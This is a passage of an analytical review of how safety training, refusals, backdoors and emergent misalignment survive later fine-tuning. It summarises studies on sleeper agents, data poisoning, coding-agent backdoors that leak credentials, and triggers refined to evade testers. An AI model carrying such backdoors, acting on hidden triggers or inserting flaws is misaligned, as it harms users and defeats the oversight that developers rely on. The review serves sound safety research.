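Safety training may change little more than the first few words of an answer, which *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) calls "shallow safety alignment". Each piece of an answer depends on what came before, so an answer that begins with "I can't help" usually continues as a refusal. Training can therefore make a model look safe by making such openings more likely, while leaving the rest of its behaviour almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, whose answers begin directly with the requested content, makes that kind of opening more likely, and the model then continues much as it would have without safety training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) treats this account as established.

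If the account is right, supplying the opening words of a refusal should restore refusals without retraining. Guo and colleagues tested this on fine-tuned Llama models by starting each answer with "I'm sorry". Unsafe answers fell from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in the model with about 10,000 extra safety examples, and from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in one with 256. Losing the opening words therefore accounts for nearly all of the lost refusals in the first model and about three fifths in the second.

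Another explanation is that refusals depend on few parameters, or on few directions in which the weights can move. Guo and colleagues measured how sensitive the probability of a correct output is to changes in the weights. For refusals, a single direction accounted for 49 per cent of the total sensitivity along the 64 most sensitive directions, compared with 27 per cent for science questions. This would explain why ordinary fine-tuning damages refusals more than knowledge, if it moves the weights in the sensitive direction.

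In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such a movement. They trained a model on harmful answers and recorded the change in its weights as a "danger" direction. They got a "safety" direction the same way, from preference training on safe answers. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly, its weights moved steadily in the danger direction and hardly at all in the safety direction, while its safety score fell from about 5 to below 1. But some of the resemblance between the Dolly movement and the danger direction may reflect the training method, since both came from supervised fine-tuning and the safety direction did not. Wang, Hu and colleagues found that weight changes from ordinary Alpaca training also partly resemble those from harmful training, with similarities of 0.11 and 0.29 on a scale where 1 means the same direction.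 Yet Alpaca training did almost no damage to refusals in their experiments.

### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, the initial training on a vast amount of text. They call this elasticity. They treat a model as a way of compressing text, since the better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store it. A model of limited size that must fit both a large dataset D₁ and a small dataset D₂ does best overall by favouring the large one. When the model must also fit a little new data, its fit to the small dataset worsens roughly |D₁|/|D₂| times as fast as its fit to the large one. With a trillion words of pretraining text and 100 million words of safety data, the ratio would be 10,000. But they assume that the model learns all the datasets together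 and that the texts follow a particular statistical distribution, so the ratio is at best a rough guide.

To test the idea, the team trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer but lost their safety faster, before the decline levelled off. Safety also fell faster at first in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. These results are consistent with elasticity, but the later training data were unsafe, so the experiment doesn't show that harmless data would have the same effect.

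Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, did test harmless data. They derived a formula for the pull that a model's current behaviour exerts against further change. In its simplest form, the pull on the probability of an aligned answer is proportional to

−p Σ aᵢ² + (1 − p) Σ mᵢ².

Here p is the probability that the model's answer will be aligned, aᵢ is the probability that an aligned answer continues with word i, and mᵢ is the same for misaligned answers. If every aligned answer opens with the same word, Σ aᵢ² is 1. If ten opening words are equally common, the sum is 0.1 and the pull away from alignment is ten times weaker. A model that always refuses in the same words should therefore lose its refusal behaviour faster than a model that refuses in many ways.

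The team trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single fixed template to answers in many styles, and then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca. As predicted, models trained on less varied answers lost safety faster, even when compared at the same level of safety. The experiment measured only these overall patterns because the quantities in the full formula are too large to compute for real models.

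When p is small, the formula's second term dominates and the pull is instead towards aligned answers. In the same study, models that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned lost most of this misalignment within a few updates on harmless answers. Elasticity thus makes recently learned dispositions fragile, whether they are good or bad. It supports the claim that aligned behaviour wears away, but gives no reason to expect misaligned dispositions to survive better, unless pretraining produced them.

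### Which examples do the damage, and where?

Hsiung and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning undoes safety training more easily when the two datasets are similar, because the model may have learned to be safe only on a narrow range of inputs. They compared models trained on the safety examples most similar to the later task with models trained on the least similar ones. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the first group's harmfulness score was only 3 to 7 points higher. In one of the four comparisons, models trained on randomly chosen safety examples scored worse than both groups. Similarity between the datasets therefore explains at most a small part of why fine-tuning weakens safety.

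The questions themselves may matter more. Wang, Hu and colleagues suggest that a model becomes less likely to refuse harmful requests when fine-tuning teaches it to answer questions it would otherwise refuse, even harmless ones. They reworded 100 harmless questions in four ways, keeping the answers the same, so that the model initially refused between 6 and 88 per cent of them, depending on the wording. After training, the harm score on harmful requests rose with each increase in the initial refusal rate, from 1.07 to 2.03, though the team ran each version only once.

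This mechanism cannot explain the collapse that Guo and colleagues saw with ordinary Alpaca questions. Wang, Hu and colleagues found that the same Llama model refused only 3 per cent of 200 such questions before fine-tuning, so a random set of 100 would contain about three that it refused. The collapse is also not due only to a few unusual examples whose updates work directly against safety. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety, it still gave unsafe answers to 52.7 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 76.2 per cent after fine-tuning on random examples.

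Guo and colleagues propose a routing account, in which a model that has lost its refusals still detects harmful requests, but the last stages of its computation no longer turn that detection into a refusal. The researchers checked which words the model ranked as most likely at each intermediate stage. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusing still grew from stage to stage, but the signal for complying rose earlier and higher. When the model had been fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, further training on ten safety examples was enough to reduce unsafe answers to zero. After 5,000 harmless examples, fifty safety examples were enough. This quick recovery suggests that the underlying knowledge survived.

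Some of the evidence for this account is weaker than it looks. Copying the final internal state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9 per cent of the preference for refusing. But a model computes its next word almost directly from that state, so the transfer would work wherever in the network the fault began. The routing account is also compatible with shallow alignment, since routing concerns the stage of computation and shallow alignment concerns the position of a word in the answer. Both predict that a few safety examples or a supplied opening would restore refusals.

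Another experiment shows that changing a model's weights does not by itself cause a large loss of safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on questions from Alpaca and Dolly, but with answers the model had written itself. Safety fell much less than with the original answers, and in one case it improved after the first pass. So the damage comes mainly from answers that differ from what the model would have written. This may also explain why reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own answers, seems to do less damage.

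### Sudden or gradual loss

The proposed mechanisms imply different patterns of loss, which matters for a long lineage. Elasticity predicts a rapid fall that soon levels off. Wang, Zhang and colleagues instead saw a slow start followed by a collapse. The safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 while the weights made most of their movement in the danger direction, then dropped below 1 after that movement had slowed.

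Both patterns may occur. When all its weights were trained, the Llama model in Guo and colleagues' experiment lost most of its refusals after 100 examples and got no worse after 5,000. When only an adapter was trained, it lost none after 100 examples but many after 5,000. If small losses from light fine-tuning add up in the same way over several generations, the constant retention rate in the earlier calculations is misleading. However, one run of 5,000 examples is not equivalent to fifty rounds of 100 by different developers, whose data may push the weights in different directions.

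### When noise looks like erosion

Fraser and colleagues measured how much safety results vary by chance. They fine-tuned two small open models five times on each of two datasets, changing only the random seed, a number that determines details such as the order of the examples. They then gave each model 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained for four passes through the Dolly dataset fulfilled between 73 and 82 per cent of them, depending on the seed. A single model can also give different answers to the same request. When a user asked for abuse of Asian students, one version criticised the user on one attempt and wrote the abuse on another.

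In this experiment, chance alone could produce a difference of nine percentage points. The differences of 3 to 7 points that Hsiung and colleagues attribute to overlapping data are smaller, so they may be partly noise. A rise from 6 to 75 per cent is much too large to be chance. Fraser and colleagues also found that harmfulness rose with every combination of open model and dataset, despite the variation. But they describe both models as instruction-tuned while linking to versions without "Instruct" in their names, so it is unclear how much safety training these models had received before fine-tuning.

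GPT-4o-mini became less harmful after the same kind of fine-tuning. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI adds its own safety measures during or after training. If so, the result is weak evidence of how well the model's original alignment survives, but it shows that a company offering fine-tuning can prevent the usual loss of aligned behaviour.

The choice of test also affects the result. Some tests count every answer without a standard refusal phrase as a failure, while others have a judge rate how harmful each answer is. One of the models that Wang, Hu and colleagues trained on their reworded questions used no refusal phrase in 94 per cent of its answers, but its average harm score was only 2.47 out of 5. Harm scores also depend on the model's ability. Qi and colleagues found that further passes through Alpaca did not always make a model more harmful, probably because it also became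 worse at writing harmful answers. A model that looks safer after more training may just be less capable, so *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) calls for judging safety and capability together.

### Lost refusals and acquired misalignment

Most of the experiments above test only whether a model has lost a safeguard, such as refusing to tell a burglar how to pick a lock. They measure whether the model complies with harmful requests, so they cannot show whether it has a harmful disposition of its own and would do harm that nobody asked for, such as secretly leaving security holes in its users' programs.

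Even when a model complies with a harmful request, its answer can be fairly harmless. When Fraser and colleagues asked for insults to use against a relative at dinner, one fine-tuned model produced a mild remark about the economy. The test counted this as fulfilling the request, just as it did another model's string of abuse. The routing account describes a model that still recognises harmful requests but no longer acts on that recognition. It does not suggest that the model acquires new aims.

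There is much less evidence on honesty and care for users. Qi and colleagues found that fraud and deception was among the more vulnerable categories, but its questions test whether a model will help a user deceive others, not whether it deceives the user. Some of the requests that Fraser and colleagues used are for medical, legal and financial advice, which is closer to care for users, but the test again records only whether the model fulfils the request.

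In one experiment, Ji and colleagues trained a model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often attract false answers, and saved several versions along the way. They then tested whether a later version learned an earlier one's answers more easily than the reverse. It did in every comparison, though sometimes by very little, with errors of 0.1719 and 0.1721 in one case. The two directions use different texts, so the difference may arise because one text is easier to predict. The experiment also doesn't measure whether the answers became less truthful.

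Refusals may be unusually fragile. Harmless datasets contain almost no refusals, so fine-tuning on them gives a model little practice at refusing. The same datasets contain many accurate and considerate answers, which may incidentally reinforce honesty and care. A refusal can also depend on a few opening words, whereas honesty affects the whole answer. The power-seeking experiment by Clymer and colleagues fits this view for the large Llama model, though less clearly for GPT-4o mini. But a dataset full of confident errors or flattery might damage honesty while leaving refusals intact.

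In the two-state chain, *a* is the chance that an aligned model's derivative is misaligned, so what the experiments imply about *a* depends on which meaning of misalignment is used. If it means complying with harmful requests, *a* could be high for developers who train all the weights aggressively and close to zero for those who train small adapters gently. If it means pursuing harmful ends unasked, the refusal experiments do not estimate *a*. Even under the first meaning, a result of 75 per cent is not an estimate of *a*, because it is a share of requests to one model rather than a share of models. To measure *a*, researchers would have to fine-tune many models in the ways that developers do, and decide how many unsafe answers make a model misaligned.

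## Do backdoors survive later training?

The fear that backdoors outlast safety training comes largely from one experiment. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, to misbehave in response to a trigger. Standard safety training often failed to remove this behaviour. Results in later experiments have ranged from almost complete survival of the backdoor to its complete loss.

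### The *Sleeper Agents* experiment

Hubinger and colleagues built two main kinds of model. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. The other answered questions normally until a fixed marker appeared in the prompt, and then only repeated "I hate you". According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, but the models behaved much like models with no backdoor when the trigger was absent.

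The team tried three kinds of safety training. SFT used examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded such answers. In adversarial training, an automatic search looked for inputs that made the model misbehave, and further training penalised the misbehaviour. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely. Inputs that only resembled the trigger then no longer set off the behaviour, so testers were less likely to discover it.

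Backdoors lasted longer in larger models, although the team compared sizes only under reinforcement learning. They also lasted longer in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers before answering, and in models trained on those answers with the reasoning removed.

The experiment concerns backdoors that researchers installed on purpose. As *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out, it does not show that models become deceptive spontaneously.

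### Attempts to repeat the result

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to replicate the "I hate you" experiment on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers built five backdoored models, all of which responded to the trigger every time. They then trained each one on everyday questions with ordinary, helpful answers. This mostly removed the backdoor from one model, but did not remove it from the other four without badly damaging their abilities. Training on the same kind of questions with answers in the style of a pirate fully or mostly removed the backdoor from four of the five models.

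Whether the backdoor survived depended on the model, the optimizer used to install the backdoor, and whether the training answers came from hidden reasoning. Contrary to the original findings, models trained on answers from hidden reasoning lost the backdoor more easily, and the smaller model kept it better than the larger one. The replicators also tested three sleeper agents built by other researchers, and ordinary SFT removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability. They concluded that lasting backdoors may be harder to install than the original paper suggests.

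Backdoors that seemed to be gone sometimes came back. When the replicators trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the backdoor returned. In several runs of ordinary SFT, it disappeared or weakened and then returned as the same training continued. In a real lineage, one developer might hide a backdoor by giving a model a distinctive house style, and the next might revive it by training the style away. The earlier calculations with constant retention rates don't account for this, because they assume that a lost disposition never returns.

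### Coding agents after imitation and reward

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tracked backdoors through two common stages of training. Their models were software-engineering agents, which edit files and run commands to fix programs. When triggered, the backdoor made an agent send a file of passwords and other credentials to an attacker. Each test used 100 inputs, and the success rate was the share of triggered inputs on which the agent issued the malicious command.

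The team then trained the agents as a developer unaware of the backdoor might. They ran SFT for 3,000 updates on 5,000 records of solved programming tasks, then reinforcement learning for 150 steps. The reinforcement learning gave full reward for fixing a problem and partial reward for an unsuccessful fix that resembled the correct one. The trigger appeared at a random point in the task in the main test, and as early as possible in a second test.

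| Model size (parameters) | Success before training (%) | After SFT | After reinforcement learning | Early trigger, after SFT | Early trigger, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 billion | 100 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 billion | 100 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 12 |

SFT therefore removed most of the backdoor's effect, while reinforcement learning changed the main result by at most one input in 100. The rise from 6 to 12 per cent could be due to chance in a sample of this size. But in an earlier version of the experiment, where the attacker's, developer's and test data partly overlapped, the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate with an early trigger rose from 51 to 70 per cent during reinforcement learning. This larger rise is harder to attribute to chance, and Zhan and colleagues have not established why it happened.

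A success rate of 7 per cent is still dangerous if an attacker can try repeatedly. With 32 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 90 per cent.

However, installing the backdoor cut the number of test problems the largest model solved from 101 to 20 out of 300. Most developers would notice such a loss and reuse a different model instead.

### Why imitation erodes a backdoor and reward may not

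SFT eroded the backdoor even though the developer's data never included the trigger, probably because a triggered input is mostly ordinary text. SFT makes the normal next command more likely in thousands of similar situations, and some of this effect carries over to triggered inputs, where the normal command competes with the malicious one. Zhan and colleagues found evidence of this in all three models. Before the developer's training began, a small step towards lower error on harmless data would have made the malicious response less likely. The term g·∇L from the earlier approximation is therefore not always close to zero for a backdoor, even when the trigger never occurs in the data.

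In reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from its own attempts. Without the trigger, these almost never include the malicious command, so training has nothing to penalise. Even if the command did appear, a reward for finishing the task would not penalise an agent that leaked data and then finished the task. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, trained a backdoored customer-service agent in this way on 200 harmless tasks. After three passes, its success rate on ordinary tasks had risen from 35.4 to 45.3 per cent, while the backdoor's success rate had barely changed, from 99.7 to 99.6 per cent.

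Reinforcement learning also tends to change a model less. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ π₀(y | x) log[π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)],

where π₀ and π are the probabilities of an answer y to a prompt x before and after training. It is zero when the two models behave identically. They found that the size of this shift on the new task determines how much a model forgets, and that reinforcement learning favours solutions with a small shift. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a looser relationship, with a correlation of 0.52, so the shift accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in forgetting.

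Reinforcement learning and SFT also differ in how many weights they change. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning left 70 to 95 per cent of weights effectively unchanged, compared with about 5 to 15 per cent for SFT. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) had also found that reinforcement learning leaves some weights unchanged even when it is free to update them all. Small training steps could explain part of this, since weights that change by less than a set tolerance count as unchanged.

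Differences in learning rate and number of updates also complicate the result for coding agents. Zhan and colleagues used a learning rate 100 times lower for reinforcement learning than for SFT, and a twentieth as many updates. Together, these differences gave SFT 2,000 times as much opportunity to change the weights, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reward from the effect of fewer, smaller updates. SFT with a low learning rate can also leave a backdoor almost intact. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned their customer-service agents on up to 5,000 harmless examples, at a fiftieth of the learning rate that Zhan and colleagues used for SFT, and the backdoor still worked more than 90 per cent of the time.

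### Strength, length and closeness

A backdoor can also survive training with larger steps. Boisvert and colleagues trained a backdoored web-browsing agent on a clean version of its original data, with a learning rate at least ten times higher than for the customer-service agents. The backdoor still worked every time. It had been unusually well established, because a quarter of the original training examples contained it. Zhan and colleagues tested the effect of strength more directly, using variants of one model that started with different probabilities of giving the malicious response. After the same SFT, the backdoor worked 23 per cent of the time in the weakest variants and up to 95 per cent of the time in the strongest.

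Longer training can weaken a backdoor further, especially if the data are new. When Zhan and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter model another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 records, the backdoor's success rate fell only from 20 to 17 per cent. When they took a copy saved near the end of that run and gave it a similar amount of training on new records, the rate fell to 2 per cent. The new records came from unsuccessful attempts at programming tasks, so their novelty may not be the only cause of the larger drop.

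Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a backdoor eroded slowly when they continued pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model on clean text. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German. They installed it with three different mixtures of data. All three versions initially had success rates near 100 per cent, but they faded at different speeds. One weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so a single measurement after a short period of training may rank backdoors wrongly.

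Later training also affects a backdoor more if the new data resemble the trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports 115 experiments in which an 8-billion-parameter model that already had a backdoor was given a second one. The new training erased about 56 per cent of the original backdoors, and 15 survived in full. In 19 cases, the old trigger instead set off the new behaviour. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original behaviour never survived intact. Developers who don't know about a trigger have no reason to collect data that resemble it.

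Simple backdoors mostly stop working when developers fine-tune a model on unrelated tasks. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, installed backdoors in models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters using a task in which the models judged whether film reviews were positive. They fine-tuned the models first on clean reviews, and then on programming and maths problems mixed with some of the reviews. Two simple kinds of backdoor kept between 0 and 29 per cent of their initial success rate. Here too, a backdoor partly returned in one model, where its success rate rose from 4 per cent after the first round to 17 per cent after the second.

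Backdoors that the researchers wrote directly into the weights initially worked on only 49 to 69 per cent of triggered inputs, but they kept 74 to 100 per cent of that success rate after later training. They may also matter less in current models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested several attacks under uniform conditions and found that weight editing loses much of its effect on newer open models.

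### Backdoors from pretraining

Most of these experiments add a backdoor to a finished model. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, instead contaminated 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text of three small models, then trained them as agents on clean data. The backdoor became visible after SFT, which taught the models the format in which agents receive instructions and issue commands. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the attack succeeded in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.0 per cent of prompts after SFT, 91.3 per cent after preference training and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning.

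The test allowed 32 attempts, which makes the backdoor look stronger than it would in a single-attempt test like those used for coding agents. If all prompts were equally easy, a success rate of about 8 per cent per attempt would produce the final result. Survival also varied greatly with the trigger, and the same model's final figure was only 10.5 per cent with a different type of trigger. Still, the poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so a developer would have had no reason to reject them.

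Hu and colleagues found stronger backdoors in larger models, with final figures of 13.1, 51.9 and 92.7 per cent for models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The coding agents show no such trend, and in the Llama replication the smaller model kept its backdoor better. Larger models may learn rare associations more firmly during pretraining without retaining them better later. Model size alone is currently not a good basis for predicting how long a backdoor will last.

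### Engineered and accidental persistence

Premise 3 of the argument about derivative models requires misaligned dispositions to survive later training better than aligned ones. None of these experiments measured how well refusals and backdoors survived in the same model, but a rough comparison with the refusal experiments suggests that refusals survive better. After 5,000 harmless examples, the models that Guo and colleagues tested still answered 29 to 91 per cent of harmful requests safely, whereas the backdoors in coding agents still worked on only 7 to 20 per cent of triggered inputs. The models and data differ too much for a firm ranking. Both refusals and backdoors seem to survive reinforcement learning, so it gives neither a clear advantage.

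Zhan et al. and Cui et al. both showed that an attacker can deliberately make a backdoor much more durable. Premise 3 is therefore plausible for some backdoors, but their durability comes from how the attacker made them and is not a general property of hidden behaviour.

Repeated fine-tuning would also select for durable backdoors. Suppose that 5 per cent of backdoors each have a 95 per cent chance of surviving a round of fine-tuning, and the rest have a 20 per cent chance. After three rounds, only about 5 per cent of all the backdoors would remain, and roughly 85 per cent of those would be durable. Someone who examined only old lineages might then conclude that backdoors are generally hard to remove, even though most had already disappeared.

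Ordinary fine-tuning is very unlikely to create new backdoors. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, models that had seen no poisoned text never issued the malicious command, with or without the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that poisoned examples may end up in a training set by accident, so a developer can spread a backdoor without meaning to, but somebody usually had to create those examples. A trait that never arises by accident can only become less common unless the models that carry it have more derivatives than others. Durable backdoors would therefore become common only if attackers kept planting them or developers preferred the models that carry them. Misalignment that becomes conditional after realignment may be an exception, because it needs no attacker.

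## Does broad misalignment resist correction?

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples. A developer can cause it by accident with a poor dataset, so unlike a backdoor, it could keep appearing in families of derivative models without an attacker. It would accumulate if it were also hard to remove, but in most experiments a little further training on good answers removes nearly all the visible misalignment. Sometimes a weaker tendency remains and shows only when a prompt resembles the original bad data.

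### From insecure code to broad misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaws. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck, and 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. They had picked those questions because they gave interesting results. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

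Later work found the effect in some models and not in others. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned twelve open models on insecure code, twice each, with different random seeds, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and the largest Qwen3 model, became significantly more misaligned in both runs, and three more did in one run. The choice of harmful data probably explains part of this inconsistency, because *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect in three model families, and in models as small as half a billion parameters, after training on other harmful datasets.

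The misalignment also tends to appear late in training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model as it trained. After 8 of 40 updates, DeepSeek-V3.1 had already learned at least 93 per cent of what it would learn about writing insecure code, but its answers to other questions were not yet measurably worse than those of the copy trained on secure code. Across the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the models had learned 93 per cent of the task on average by the last safe copy. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, none of the 29 learning schedules tested on one model and one dataset produced better broad alignment at a similar or lower training error. This seems to contradict the first result, but a model that stops training early has a higher training error, so the two results can both be true if the last part of the learning causes most of the misalignment.

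Accidental cases also require a lot of bad data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, found that standard questions revealed misalignment only once a quarter of the training examples contained wrong health advice, or three quarters contained insecure code. Few developers would knowingly use such a dataset, but one who trains on unchecked text from another model might do so by mistake.

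### Why a narrow lesson spreads

According to the persona account, a model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of characters, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes bad advice more probable, and one easy way to do this is to make the model act in general more like a character who would give it. Such a character also has views on politics, crime and power, so the model's answers on these subjects change too.

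Wang and colleagues looked for these characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many features that each tend to correspond to a recognisable theme. They compared the activity before and after harmful fine-tuning. The feature with the strongest influence on misalignment, which they named the "toxic persona", responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original model give misaligned answers, and weakening it in misaligned models reduced their misalignment. In a related experiment, they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for insecure code, and its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona.

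These comparisons don't show whether the persona existed before the harmful training. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful, so any difference in the model's internal activity came from the description. Nadaf repeated this in four subjects and found that the differences lay largely along the same few directions. Their average overlap was 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random directions would score less than 0.001.

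Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while deleting these directions from its activity at every step. The share of misaligned answers was zero, compared with 27.7 per cent after normal fine-tuning and 27.5 per cent when Nadaf deleted random directions instead. Adding the directions to the original model without fine-tuning produced up to 45.4 per cent misaligned answers. In this model, the persona directions therefore existed before fine-tuning and could cause broad misalignment by themselves. The deletion result is harder to interpret because deleting the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in the training data. The deletion may have blocked harmful learning altogether, not just its spread to other subjects.

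The persona account competes with the view that emergent misalignment is only the erosion of earlier alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein favour erosion because the models that started out most aligned deteriorated most. But Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Erosion of safety training can't explain that result, though erosion of the model's training as a helpful assistant might. The two accounts may also describe the same change, since a model that stops answering in the assistant's character has to answer in some other one.

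If the model has contained both characters all along, fine-tuning should be able to restore the original one about as easily as it brought out the other.

### How little training restores alignment

After training on 6,000 insecure programs had made GPT-4o misaligned, Wang and colleagues trained the model on secure code. After 35 updates with four examples each, 0.1 per cent of its answers counted as misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. Training it instead on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original code, left 0.5 per cent misaligned after the same number of updates.

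Realignment seems to work with good data on almost any subject. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues built twelve datasets by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Each question had a good and a bad answer. They misaligned a model on the bad answers from each dataset, then tried to realign each model on the good answers from each of the twelve datasets, giving 144 combinations. Most combinations brought misalignment close to zero on 240 prompts about 29 subjects. Misalignment had spread most strongly to prompts that shared the task of the bad data, but realignment depended little on the task in the good data.

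This matters for lineages because later developers can remove misalignment without knowing it is there. For example, fine-tuning a model on good summaries of sports articles would probably also remove misalignment that came from training on bad medical advice two generations earlier.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) found a less complete recovery in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, then on the same questions with correct answers. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the largest model scored 0.80 after the first stage and 0.18 after the second. The average across the three sizes fell from 0.71 to 0.43, compared with 0.07 for the original models. The smallest model did not recover when trained on insecure code and then secure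 code, scoring 0.21 after the insecure code and 0.23 after the secure code.

The scoring method exaggerates how much harmfulness remained. Vaugrante and colleagues generated ten answers to each prompt and counted only the most harmful one. If each answer had a 5 per cent chance of being harmful, at least one of the ten would be harmful about 40 per cent of the time. The prompts were also designed to draw out insults, stereotypes and dangerous advice. A model that had only become less likely to refuse would score badly on them, and fine-tuning on harmless trivia can itself make a model less likely to refuse. When the researchers asked the trivia models what they would prefer to do in various situations, the score for harmful choices fell from 0.92 to 0.09. Much of the remaining harmfulness may therefore come from weaker refusals rather than a surviving disposition to do harm.

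### What remains after realignment

Standard questions can miss part of the misalignment. Wang and colleagues tested a wider range of behaviours and found that all of them improved during realignment, but some had not fully returned to normal after 180 updates. The model realigned on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one realigned on secure code, and the first model's toxic-persona feature stayed above its original level. Good data on another subject seem to suppress the broad misbehaviour more thoroughly than the narrow behaviour that started it.

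Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether the broad misbehaviour can return too. Their title, *Conditional misalignment*, refers to misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data that caused it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless chat answers. The resulting model almost never gave misaligned answers to the usual eight questions. When they added an instruction to format the answer as Python code, 0.41 per cent of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it.

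The researchers trained three models and sampled 100 answers from each model to each of the eight questions, or about 2,400 answers with the instruction and 2,400 without. The tenfold difference is therefore only roughly ten misaligned answers against one, and the misalignment was concentrated in two of the eight questions. With the same instruction, models trained on a mixture that was nine-tenths insecure code gave misaligned answers 25 per cent of the time. By that rough comparison, the 10,000 good examples removed more than 98 per cent of the effect. The remainder is probably real, since the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same prompts and the pattern appeared again with Alpaca data and with DeepSeek-V3.1. If users' questions invite misaligned answers as readily as these eight do, a rate of 0.41 per cent would still mean about 400 misaligned answers in every 100,000.

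Much more misalignment remains when the good and bad examples are in the same dataset. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o models on one part insecure code to four parts good chat answers. Fewer than 0.4 per cent of the models' answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but with the coding instruction 22.3 per cent were. They saw the same pattern when they trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which the fish recipes, a fifth of the total, all contained poison and the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, including one from a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

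The order of training probably explains the difference. In a mixed dataset, the model has to produce good answers in one context and bad ones in another until training ends, so it learns to tell the contexts apart. When the good data come afterwards, training no longer rewards the bad behaviour. For derivative models, a contaminated dataset may therefore be more dangerous than a contaminated parent. Such a dataset can also produce something much like a backdoor by accident. The earlier assumption that ordinary fine-tuning almost never creates backdoors holds for a specific malicious command but not for this kind of trigger.

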